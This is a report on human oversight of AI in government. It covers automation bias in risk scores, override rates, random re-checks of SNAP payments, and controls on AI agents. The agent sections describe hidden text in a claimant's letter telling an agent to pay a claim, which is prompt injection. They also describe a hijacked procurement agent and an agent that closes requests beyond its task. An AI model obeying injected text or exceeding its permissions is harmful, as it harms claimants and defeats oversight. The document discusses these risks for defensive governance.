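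*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with those they saw. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's launch. Most wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some differed by many points.

Workers were good at noticing families whose risk the tool had understated. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have been marked mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

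The officials did less well when the tool overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of all calls marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those that the fault had marked by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but most of the wrongly flagged families were still investigated. Overrides needed a supervisor's approval, which may have discouraged them.

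"Wrong" here means different from what the model should have calculated, whether or not the score reflected the child's actual risk. Overriding a correctly calculated score could also be the right decision, because a family with a troubled history may face a trivial new allegation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among the investigated calls that scored 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. That supports the workers' judgement about whom to investigate, but the selective outcomes problem remains, because nobody visited the families they screened out.

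The workers may not have detected any fault. They could hear the call and look up the county's records, which still contained the missing history. A worker who judged the family from those sources would tend to agree with the correct score without suspecting that the displayed one was wrong. This independent judgment protected the children, and the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

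The tool did change decisions. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but for calls that met the standard for mandatory investigation it rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this rise to the tool because they know of no other change at the time. Puzzlingly, though, high-risk calls with wrongly low scores did not lag behind other high-risk calls. Perhaps working with the tool made staff pay more attention to family history, as the Colorado trial also suggests, but a before-and-after comparison cannot confirm this.

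### Judges and risk scores over time

Kentucky made pretrial risk scores mandatory in 2011. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson attributed this to judges "going back to their prior ways".

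Something similar happened in Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. The system recommended an alternative to prison or jail for nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who should be alike in most other ways. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people it covered. Their use of the scores appeared to decline over time.

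The scores did not reduce the total number of nonviolent offenders locked up, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who had high scores because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Adopting the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, while full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again interpret such departures from the scores as a sign that judges had other objectives.

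An agency that judged those overrides only by who reoffended could easily mistake leniency towards a 19-year-old for a failure to predict risk. The judge may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more. The same problem affects any tool that predicts only part of what an official has to consider.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence of over-reliance, and think judges' declining use of the scores in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. This conclusion is reasonable for judges as a group, but a score could lose influence on average and still mislead judges when they follow it. Judges also have more independence than most officials who use AI.

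Averages can also hide large differences between reviewers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues in which some of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. Less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address hardly predicted misconduct. The sample is small, but the results suggest an agency could learn more from what its best reviewers look at than from its overall override rate.

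### Override records in Spain and Poland

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, and the result affects what protection she receives. Officers complete a standard form after a report and another as the case develops. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) put the number of active cases at around 60,000 at any time. Officers can raise the calculated risk but not lower it, a rule meant to keep the system from leaving a victim unprotected.

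An audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's score in about 95% of cases. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) says that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs, and calls this automation bias. That claim depends on the warning signs, because a 95% agreement rate alone would not show automation bias, especially since officers could not lower a score that was too high.

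Advisers at Poland's job centres overrode the algorithm even less often, changing fewer than one in 100 of the categories it assigned to unemployed people, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Some managers opposed overrides, which is a separate reason to doubt that advisers reviewed the categories properly. Still, the record does not show how many categories were wrong. That would be hard to find out, because no one can observe whether training would have led to a job for a person who was denied it because of their category.

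A low override rate is consistent with both an accurate system and a passive reviewer. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 recommendations and override 50 of them:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 | 30 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 | 20 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 15% |
| False override rate | 0.5% | 2.5% |
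| Errors left after review | 10 | 190 |

Both offices report an override rate of 5%, but Office B leaves 19 times as many errors. A high rate is no easier to interpret, as the Dane County judge's frequent but unhelpful overrides show. An agency can still use the rate to decide when to investigate. If the rate suddenly halves, for example, the tool may have improved, or a manager may have started questioning overrides. To find out which, the agency has to recheck a random sample of cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the tool.

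### Where field and laboratory results agree and clash

In both settings, officials usually combine AI advice with their own judgement. The professionals who chose job and loan applicants for the Joint Research Centre followed the AI only loosely, much as the judge in Dane County did. A useful tool can improve decisions even if people are poor at spotting its errors. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered more questions correctly with a chatbot, and the Colorado teams seem to have chosen better which children to investigate.

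The findings differ most on how officials respond to wrong advice. Wrong suggestions badly misled the Los Angeles caseworkers, even on easy questions, while the Allegheny workers were mostly not misled by scores that were too low. Differences in the task could explain this. The Allegheny workers had information from the call and the county's records, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers were asked not to look anything up. A chatbot also suggests a complete answer, while an official given a risk score must still decide what to do.

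The kind of error probably matters too. The fault in Allegheny removed facts that could be found elsewhere, so workers did not need to understand the model to reach a better judgement. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most wrong digits but few errors that required them to apply a rule. Field workers might do just as badly with a tool that processed every record correctly but produced the wrong conclusion. Researchers could test this by giving the same officials both kinds of error, with and without access to the records.

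Laboratory research suggests that people become less watchful when a system is consistently accurate, but judges in Kentucky and Virginia gradually used risk scores less and returned to their own habits. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that most research on automation bias has studied diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where the right answer can be found at the time. People tend to distrust algorithms more when they forecast human behaviour, because every forecaster is sometimes visibly wrong. Dana's reviewer has to establish what she earns, which is closer to diagnosis than to forecasting, so the judges' declining use of risk scores is little reassurance that her reviewer will keep opening the payslips.

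## What monitoring data can reveal after deployment

Reviewers at Dana's agency may stop opening the payslips, and the tool may become less accurate than it was in testing. The agency has to check for both using the data it collects while people use the tool.

| Signal | When it usually appears | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in incoming claims or scores | Days | Changes in the rules, which can leave the claims looking the same |
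| Changes in the override rate | Days | Errors that reviewers accept |
| Random re-checks | Weeks | Rare errors and errors confined to small groups |
| Differences in error rates between groups | Months | Groups that the agency doesn't record |
| Complaints and appeals | Weeks to months | People who don't know about the error or cannot challenge it |
| Incident reports | After someone notices harm | Harm that staff don't connect with the tool |

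### Early signals and late ones

An agency can spot changes in incoming data early because it doesn't need to know which decisions were right. It could count the payslips that cover more than a month, or the claims that score below 60. If the share of claims scoring below 60 jumps from 20% to 30% in a week, either the claims or the tool must have changed. But the data can also stay steady while the tool makes wrong decisions. If Parliament lowered the income limit and nobody updated the tool, the claims would look normal while the tool approved people who no longer qualified.

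Appeals come later, and only from people who know something went wrong. Dana knows the agency refused her claim, but she may assume the refusal was correct. Someone underpaid by a few pounds may never notice, and hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors.

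Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 500 people, 25 of them appeal and 20 win. The successful appeals reveal only 4% of the wrongful refusals. People with strong evidence are more likely to appeal, so the 80% success rate does not mean that 80% of all refusals are wrong. But the successful appeals can still help the agency diagnose errors. If 12 of the 20 involve back pay, it knows to look for back pay in its other files.

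Some people never get a decision on their eligibility. Applicants for SNAP, the US food benefit, have to complete an interview, and in Missouri many could not get through by phone. Daw and colleagues report that callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and that nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. A federal court ruled that the congestion violated applicants' right to due process. An agency that checked only whether its files supported its decisions could miss this failure, since the files would correctly show that no interview took place. To catch it, the agency would also need to count abandoned calls and unfinished applications.

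### Re-checking 200 cases a month

Random re-checks give the most direct estimate of the error rate. Suppose Dana's tool normally errs in 4% of cases, and staff re-check 200 random cases a month. They will find eight errors in an average month, but the number will vary by chance. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of finding exactly *k* errors among *n* cases is

[*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

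The chance that an alarm set at 13 errors will sound in a given month is the sum of the probabilities of 13 or more errors. At the normal 4% error rate, the alarm would sound falsely in about 6% of months, or roughly once every year and a half. If the error rate doubled to 8%, it would sound in roughly four months out of five. If the higher rate persisted, the chance of the alarm missing it two months in a row would be about 3%.

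Lowering the alarm threshold to 11 errors would catch the doubling in 93% of months, but the false alarm rate would rise to 18%. The agency has to decide how many needless investigations it will accept to catch a problem sooner.

A smaller sample makes this trade-off worse. With 50 cases a month, an alarm set at five errors would still go off falsely about 5% of the time, but it would catch the doubling in only 37% of months.

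Even a sample of 200 can miss severe harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of claimants have irregular pay, and a fault raises the tool's error rate for them from 4% to 40%. The overall rate rises only to 5.8%, and the alarm sounds in about 38% of months. If the group's error rate only doubles, the alarm sounds in 8% of months, barely more often than when nothing is wrong. A separate monthly sample of 50 claims with irregular pay would almost certainly detect the rise to 40%.

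These calculations assume that the re-checks are correct. Staff may repeat the tool's mistakes if they see its score, so they should decide each case without it. They also need to sample the claims the tool sent straight to payment. At an hour per claim, 200 re-checks would occupy more than one full-time official, so agencies are tempted to check only suspicious cases.

### Why targeted reviews cannot give the overall error rate

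Suppose an agency handles 10,000 claims, of which 400 contain errors. A risk model flags 1,000 claims, and staff find errors in 200 of them. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 40 claims with errors, so the targeted review finds about five times as many.

But the 20% error rate in the targeted claims is five times the true overall rate of 4%. The review also doesn't show how many errors are in the 9,000 unchecked claims. If the share of errors among targeted claims rises the next month, the tool may have got worse, or the risk model may have got better at finding the tool's errors. The review may entirely miss a new kind of error that the risk model doesn't recognise.

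An agency can target its reviews and still estimate the overall error rate if it also checks a random sample of the remaining claims. Suppose staff review 1,000 targeted claims out of 10,000 and find 200 errors. They then check a random 450 of the other 9,000 and find ten errors. Each sampled claim represents 20 claims, so those ten errors suggest about 200 in that group. The estimated total is 400 errors, or 4% of all claims. This method works because every claim had a known chance of being selected.

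### Random re-checks of US food assistance

The United States has used random sampling to monitor food assistance since at least 1984. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sampling* requires each state to draw two samples every month, one of households that received SNAP benefits and one of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. A state with at least 60,000 participating households must normally review 2,400 of them a year. It can review as few as 1,020 if it agrees not to use the sample size to challenge its error rate. Staff cannot swap a difficult case for an easier one. The samples leave out some households, including those under investigation for deliberately breaking the rules.

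When state auditors review a SNAP case, they re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). They also record which part of the case was wrong and why. The causes they can record include data entry and computer programming errors, but none is specific to AI. To find out whether an AI tool caused an error, a state would need to keep its own record of what the tool did.

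The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs SNAP nationally, then re-reviews some of the states' cases. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* puts the share at about half, while *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) puts it at about a third. USDA uses both reviews to calculate each state's payment error rate, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. A household that gets $100 too much therefore does not cancel out one that gets $100 too little. Small errors, up to $58 in fiscal year 2026, do not count.

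The national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. USDA (2026) announced it in June 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33, according to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. Most errors are unintentional mistakes by households or officials, so these rates do not measure fraud.

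When states find errors, they must correct them by repaying households or recovering the money. A state with an error rate of 6% or more must also produce a plan to fix the causes. A 2025 law added a much larger penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) explains that, starting in October 2027, states with rates of at least 6% must pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs. States with rates of 13.33% or more get a delay, so a very high error rate can briefly cost a state less than a moderately high one. On 7 December 2026, Higham's *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* reported a bipartisan proposal to postpone the payments until fiscal year 2030, but it is not yet law.

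The samples are too small for such precise penalties. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a typical state's rate is uncertain by about 2.2 percentage points either way, while the middle penalty bands are only two points wide. A state measured at 8.5% cannot be reliably distinguished from one at 7.1%, but it would pay twice the share of its benefit costs. An older penalty, still in force, allows for this uncertainty by using the low end of the plausible range. A sample may therefore be large enough to prompt an investigation but too small to justify an automatic penalty.

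High stakes can also distort the measurements. USDA's *SNAP QC Update* describes how federal staff visited eight states in 2015 to check for biased reviews. One biased practice is to give cases with errors extra scrutiny after they are sampled, which can make a state's error rate look lower than it is.

The payment error rate also leaves out wrongful refusals, which are counted in the second sample. That sample has its own error rate, which does not affect how much states pay towards benefits. The rate was 43.81% in fiscal year 2024, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026). It covers procedural mistakes as well as wrong decisions, so it does not mean that 44% of the people refused were eligible. A state can reduce its payment errors by refusing doubtful claims, including some from people like Dana who qualify. FRAC believes this is already happening and points to Arizona, where the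 number of cases halved between January 2025 and February 2026. The fall alone does not show how many of the households that stopped receiving benefits were still eligible.

### A simulation of AI review before payment

In November 2026, Chohlas-Wood used SNAP's quality control records to run a simulation testing whether AI could help states get below the 6% threshold. In the simulation, an experienced official does a second check before a payment goes out. States cannot check every detail of every case, so they have to choose what to check.

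The study compares three ways of choosing what reviewers should check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the same parts of each high-risk case, such as income or housing costs. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for a reviewer to check. The third combines the two. Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

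Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on records from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and applied it to records from 2024. The simulation used errors that auditors had recorded, and no language model read any files. It assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the paperwork and that 80% of its flags would be real errors. It also assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, and that searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and corrects any errors there half the time.

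Twenty-seven jurisdictions, counting the District of Columbia, started at or above the 6% threshold in these records. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. In the 25 jurisdictions where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. AI flags alone did well in California but failed in Massachusetts, where they ran out of detectable errors before the state reached the threshold, since an AI system cannot detect errors such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

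Much of the cost advantage follows from the assumptions. Under these, a reviewer can check 12 flags in an hour, of which 9.6 on average are real errors, and correct about 7.7. A reviewer without flags can search six parts of cases in an hour and would correct three, even if all six contained errors. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and the combined method remained cheaper in most places. But the study leaves out the cost of building the system, and nobody has shown that 80% of a real system's flags would be correct. Chohlas-Wood suggests comparing AI flags with human assessments of real files before running pilots.

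AI might catch an error like Dana's, because the dates are on her payslip. However, the simulation could not test whether AI would prevent refusals like hers, since the public records include only eligible households that received benefits. It also did not measure whether false flags would delay payments or lead officials to ask for more documents.

If a state adopted the system, its random quality control sample would still measure the remaining errors, as long as the state treated the sampled cases like all the others and did not replace the sample with the AI's own flags.

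### Incidents that nobody records as AI incidents

Incident reports are useful only if staff can tell that AI was involved. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, had no reliable way of telling, according to its internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General. The office's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chatbots that staff could use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

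Inspectors found 135 chatbot prompts that staff had shared with colleagues. Seventy-nine were clinical, including 56 for writing notes about patients. The VA classed Ambient AI Scribe, another tool that drafts such notes, as high-impact and applied the required safeguards. It did neither for the chatbots, which its AI leaders compared to a search engine. The inspectors rejected this comparison because a chatbot writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

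The VA's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This does not show that the chatbots caused no errors, because the system had no category for AI, and staff might file a report under what happened to the patient without mentioning how the notes were written. The VA also could not identify which records AI had helped to write, so investigators could not check them.

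The inspectors relied on documents and interviews and did not establish that any patient had been harmed. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was made up, and 44% of those fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. With errors that common, an absence of reports is probably due more to the reporting system than to the chatbots' accuracy.

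After the inspectors raised their concerns, the VA started work on adding an AI category to its incident system and teaching staff to recognise AI-related errors. It aims to finish its response by April 2027. The category will help when someone suspects AI was involved, but labelling every AI-drafted note would help more, because staff could then check a random sample of those notes against what patients and doctors said, without waiting for anyone to report harm.

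### When the vendor changes the system

Neither chatbot could search the web during the inspection. The VA later reported that Copilot Chat had gained this ability. Its answers may be more up to date, but they can also draw on unreliable pages.

An agency can compare two versions of a tool without re-checking every case. Suppose Dana's agency runs 1,000 recent claims through the old and new versions of its tool, and they disagree on 30. Staff need to check only those 30, because the versions are either both right or both wrong on the rest. If the new version is right on 20 and the old one on ten, the new version makes ten fewer errors per 1,000 claims. But if the ten claims it gets wrong all involve irregular pay, the update has made the tool worse for people like Dana.

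Some vendors may change a system without telling the agency, or before the agency has time to test the change. The agency could run the same few hundred test claims every night and look for changes in the scores. This would work well for a scoring tool that always gives the same answer to the same claim. A chatbot's wording can vary each time, so staff would have to look for changes in accuracy instead.

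The agency also needs to record which version of the system handled each claim. If an update arrived 20 days into a 30-day month and doubled the error rate from 4% to 8%, the month's average would be only 5.3%, and the alarm at 13 errors would have about a 27% chance of sounding. Grouping the re-checks by version would make the change easier to see, though the agency might need extra re-checks after the update to be confident that the error rate had risen.

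### When to suspend a system, and who decides

OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to stop using a high-impact AI system that does not comply with its minimum practices, but it sets no error rate at which they must suspend a system. An agency that has not finished its monitoring plan may therefore have no such threshold.

Finding 13 or more errors in 200 cases would be a poor reason to shut down Dana's tool immediately, because this would happen by chance in 6% of months even with a normal error rate. The agency could instead check another 200 cases straight away and suspend refusals if it again found 13 or more errors. With a normal error rate, both samples would reach 13 only about once in 23 years of monthly checks. But if the error rate had doubled, both would reach 13 only about two-thirds of the time, so the agency would sometimes keep a faulty tool running for another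 month.

The agency could therefore set a higher threshold for immediate suspension, such as twenty errors in one sample, which would almost never occur if the tool were working normally. Some events should not need a statistical threshold, such as evidence that the tool is reading one claimant's records as another's. If the fault affects only irregular pay, the agency could send just those claims to officials and keep using the tool for the rest.

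Someone also needs the authority to act. M-25-21 makes agencies and their chief AI officers responsible for ending non-compliant uses, but it does not specify who can suspend a tool when its error rate rises. One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This makes sense for checking a single note, because the doctor who saw the patient is best placed to correct it. But a doctor cannot see that the same mistake appears in hundreds of other notes, and usually cannot switch off the chatbot for everyone.

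Dana's agency could let the supervisor who monitors the re-checks suspend refusals without asking permission. A senior official who doesn't run the tool, and whose targets don't depend on it, could then decide when refusals resume. The agency should agree on this in advance, since a manager with a growing backlog has a reason to dismiss a bad sample as chance.

After a suspension, the agency still has to find the people the tool has refused. If the monthly check raises an alarm in June, the fault may have begun in May or earlier, because the check misses a doubling about one time in five. Staff could use the version records and payslip dates to decide how far back to go, and reopen the refused claims from that period without waiting for Dana and others to appeal.

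## What interviews show about overseeing AI agents

Dana's agency can re-check a scoring tool because the tool produces one output per claim. An AI agent may take 20 steps to finish a task. For example, it might read a letter, search for a file, change a record and send a reply. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one error. An official who sees only the reply may not notice that the agent opened the wrong file.

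Agents also act on other systems. Unlike a tool that only produces a score for someone to use, an agent can make a wrong entry in a benefits database that stops a payment before anyone checks it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

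Asking someone to approve every step can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safety check that interrupts a reviewer five times with one that interrupts hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer may be clicking "approve" without reading, and can approve a harmful action by mistake. This result comes from modelling, not from a study of real reviewers.

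*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents that work on people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent do everything without asking, because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a computer command but not what it would do to the files. The reports don't show how often users caught a harmful action.

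### Six German officials

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public agencies are ready to supervise agents. They interviewed six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) for about 30 minutes each.

In these agencies, a digital project team consults specialists in the data protection or cyber security unit only when it starts a project, uses a new kind of data or adds a feature. The unit can veto the project, but it generally stops checking a system once it has approved it. Some officials said they had scaled projects down before showing them to these units. Only one official could name a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI in particular.

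Agents continually take actions worth checking, whereas occasional approval may be adequate for software that behaves the same way every day. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents will have to do much of the supervision themselves, with some central oversight. Digital NSW similarly expects people to move from completing tasks to managing agents, according to its *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) for agencies in New South Wales. But the people who know the cases best may have little time to supervise agents. The German officials said that colleagues outside digital units had limited digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw supervising imperfect tools as a burden.

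Schmitz and colleagues distinguish supervising an agent while it works, which requires knowledge of the subject, from reviewing it technically afterward. Many existing tools combine both in one control interface, although agencies usually assign them to different departments. The researchers want tools that let each group do its own job. For example, the caseworker needs to know that the agent is about to change Dana's recorded income, while an engineer reading the logs the next day needs to know how often the database rejected the agent's requests.

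They also want agencies to design the caseworker's screen with non-technical officials and in those officials' own language. Most caseworkers would not understand a request to approve "PATCH claim/4471 income_m=1730", but they could check "Change Dana's normal monthly income from £2,400 to £1,730" against a payslip. Clear wording also makes it fairer to hold caseworkers responsible for the changes they approve, because they can understand what they are approving. The 31 reports of uninformative requests suggest that unclear wording is a practical problem even for people who choose to use agents.

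However, the interviews cannot show that such a screen would help officials catch more errors. Interviewers mostly asked how agencies handle digital projects now, then asked what officials thought would have to change for agents. The answers about agents are therefore predictions by informed people, not measurements of how often officials catch an agent's errors or override it when it is right.

Six interviewees are also too few to show how common a problem is across German government, let alone elsewhere. All six had taken a course on AI that the first author coordinated, and he conducted the interviews. Most people on the course did not volunteer to be interviewed, often because of information security or privacy concerns, so the study may have missed the agencies with the most sensitive work. The interview guide allowed the interviewer to skip the questions about testing and monitoring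 if time ran short.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) reports that no current evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks.

### Controls that don't depend on reading every step

An agency can limit the harm an agent does by restricting its permissions to what the task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent had permission to do all of this. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that, where possible, agents start with permission only to read and draft. The agency can add permission to send or update something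 for the specific step that needs it.

The Canadian guide calls for human review before an agent sends or publishes anything, grants an approval, spends money or updates records, unless the action's impact is "demonstrably low" and staff can easily reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate says the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it would not ask for approval of an action it wrongly considered harmless.

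Agencies can make some actions reversible by keeping earlier versions of a record or holding letters for an hour before they go out. Other actions, such as sending someone's payslips to a stranger, are hard to undo, so the check has to come before the action.

Activity logs help staff find out what happened and whom it affected. The Government of Canada wants agencies to keep them in a system the agent cannot alter. But the six cyber security agencies acknowledge that an agent's logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find. Agencies must also decide how long to keep the logs. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that AI outputs and audit trails are not automatically federal records. Their status depends partly on whether the agency relied on them in a decision, and agencies can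 destroy some short-lived records once they no longer need them. An agency that wants to be able to explain its treatment of Dana should keep her log at least until her time to appeal runs out.

Spending and volume limits give staff time to notice a fault. Suppose a faulty agent could send 1,800 wrong letters an hour and staff notice after two hours. A limit of 50 letters an hour would reduce the number of people affected from 3,600 to 100. The agency can also use software that suspends the agent when it attempts something outside its task. This works only for behaviour that the designers anticipated, so staff also need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent itself.

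Official guidance differs on which work is suitable for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out letters about someone's rent support. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote this advice, but the UK government plans agents that will fill in forms for citizens and may later register them with a doctor. Canada's guide is more permissive, though it advises departments to start with low-risk internal work.

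In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI (DTA, 2026). It requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions and to keep people either "in the loop" or "on the loop". Someone "on the loop" supervises the agent without approving each action. In *Governing with agentic AI*, officials from several governments who work together through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, say that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

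### A letter about Dana's claim

Suppose the agency has refused Dana's claim. She writes back to explain that her £2,400 payment covers the six weeks from 14 March to 24 April, and attaches the payslip. The agency uses an AI agent to handle letters like hers.

| Step | Does it need approval? | Reason and further controls |
|---|---|---|
| Read the letter and find the claim | No | The agent can only read, and only the claim whose reference number and name match the letter |
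| Sort the letter as a question, new evidence or an appeal | No | Any letter that disputes a decision also goes to an official, and staff check a random sample of the rest |
| Acknowledge the letter | No | Ordinary software sends fixed wording that officials have already approved |
| Ask for another document by a deadline | Yes | Dana could lose her claim if she misses the deadline |
| Change her recorded income | Yes | The change could trigger a payment or another refusal |
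| Send a reply about the decision | Yes | She may rely on it, and nobody can unsend it |
| Confirm or reverse the refusal | The agent has no permission | An official decides |
| Close the case or delete a message | The agent has no permission | An attempt suspends the agent and alerts staff |

The acknowledgement is a borderline case under the Canadian guide because its impact is low but staff cannot take it back. Fixed wording solves this by leaving the agent nothing to decide. Sorting Dana's letter may matter more, though it looks harmless, because she could miss her chance to appeal if the agent files it as a general question.

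The Government of Canada gives a hypothetical example of why closing a case needs its own control. An agent drafts replies and routes requests from the public. During a busy period it also starts closing requests, because certain reply or routing actions can cause the software to mark a request as resolved. Some people receive incomplete service until employees reopen their cases. In the safer version, the agent can only draft, and any attempt to close a request pauses the agent. The example shows that an agency has to check what each permitted action triggers in other software.

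A letter could also contain hidden text instructing the agent to pay the claim, an attack known as prompt injection. Reviewers might miss the text, but an agent without permission to make payments could not carry out the instruction.

These choices greatly reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose the agency gets 400 letters a day and the agent takes ten steps for each. If approving a step takes 30 seconds, approving every step would take about 33 hours of staff time a day. If only 150 letters need approval, and an official spends three minutes on each with all the proposed actions on one screen, the work takes seven and a half hours. The official then has time to open the payslip. They may still read the draft reply and overlook the change to Dana's income, so the screen should list each effect separately.

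The official could still become careless after months of good drafts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output, moving people between tasks with and without AI, and assigning review to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved. A manager with a target for clearing letters would therefore be a poor reviewer.

### The dispute over staffing

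Some officials doubt that they have the resources for even this much review. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports a disagreement at a conference in Washington that October. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with "minimal privileges" and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. He would allow this only in an agency with a very good risk management framework, a thorough analysis of its networks and a protected zone within them.

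Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human review. He said AI already posed a real security threat, and compared using it to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for what happens.

USDA is short of staff. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce* reports that the department planned to hire nearly 16,000 people in 2026 but expected most of its hiring initiatives to produce no net gain. However, the department may not meet Rojas's conditions. Its inspector general found in May that it had missed the April deadline for OMB's minimum practices, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Rojas's view also differs from the public position of USDA, which describes human judgement and oversight as essential to all its work with AI.

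Rojas's proposal to restrict permissions and monitor the network is good at stopping an agent from reaching a system it shouldn't use, but much less useful against a wrong action that the agent has permission to take. If an agent sends Dana a letter that misstates her income, the network traffic looks normal. To check accuracy as well, the agency would also have to review a random sample of letters, which takes staff. Phogat's argument has a gap too, because an agency's responsibility for the outcome doesn't show that approving each action is the best way to prevent harm.

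The Transportation Department has a stronger argument for removing the reviewer from some tasks. One of its units does about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around seven million drivers, and believes that many fraudulent carriers escape inspection. In May 2026, its technology chief, Ankur Saini, said that for such uses he saw no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. Agents could start by asking carriers for documents. If nobody checks those carriers now, an unsupervised request should be compared with no check at all. Officials responsible for energy sites and Medicare replied that they would never replace people, but an agency could keep all its staff and still let an agent request documents without approval.

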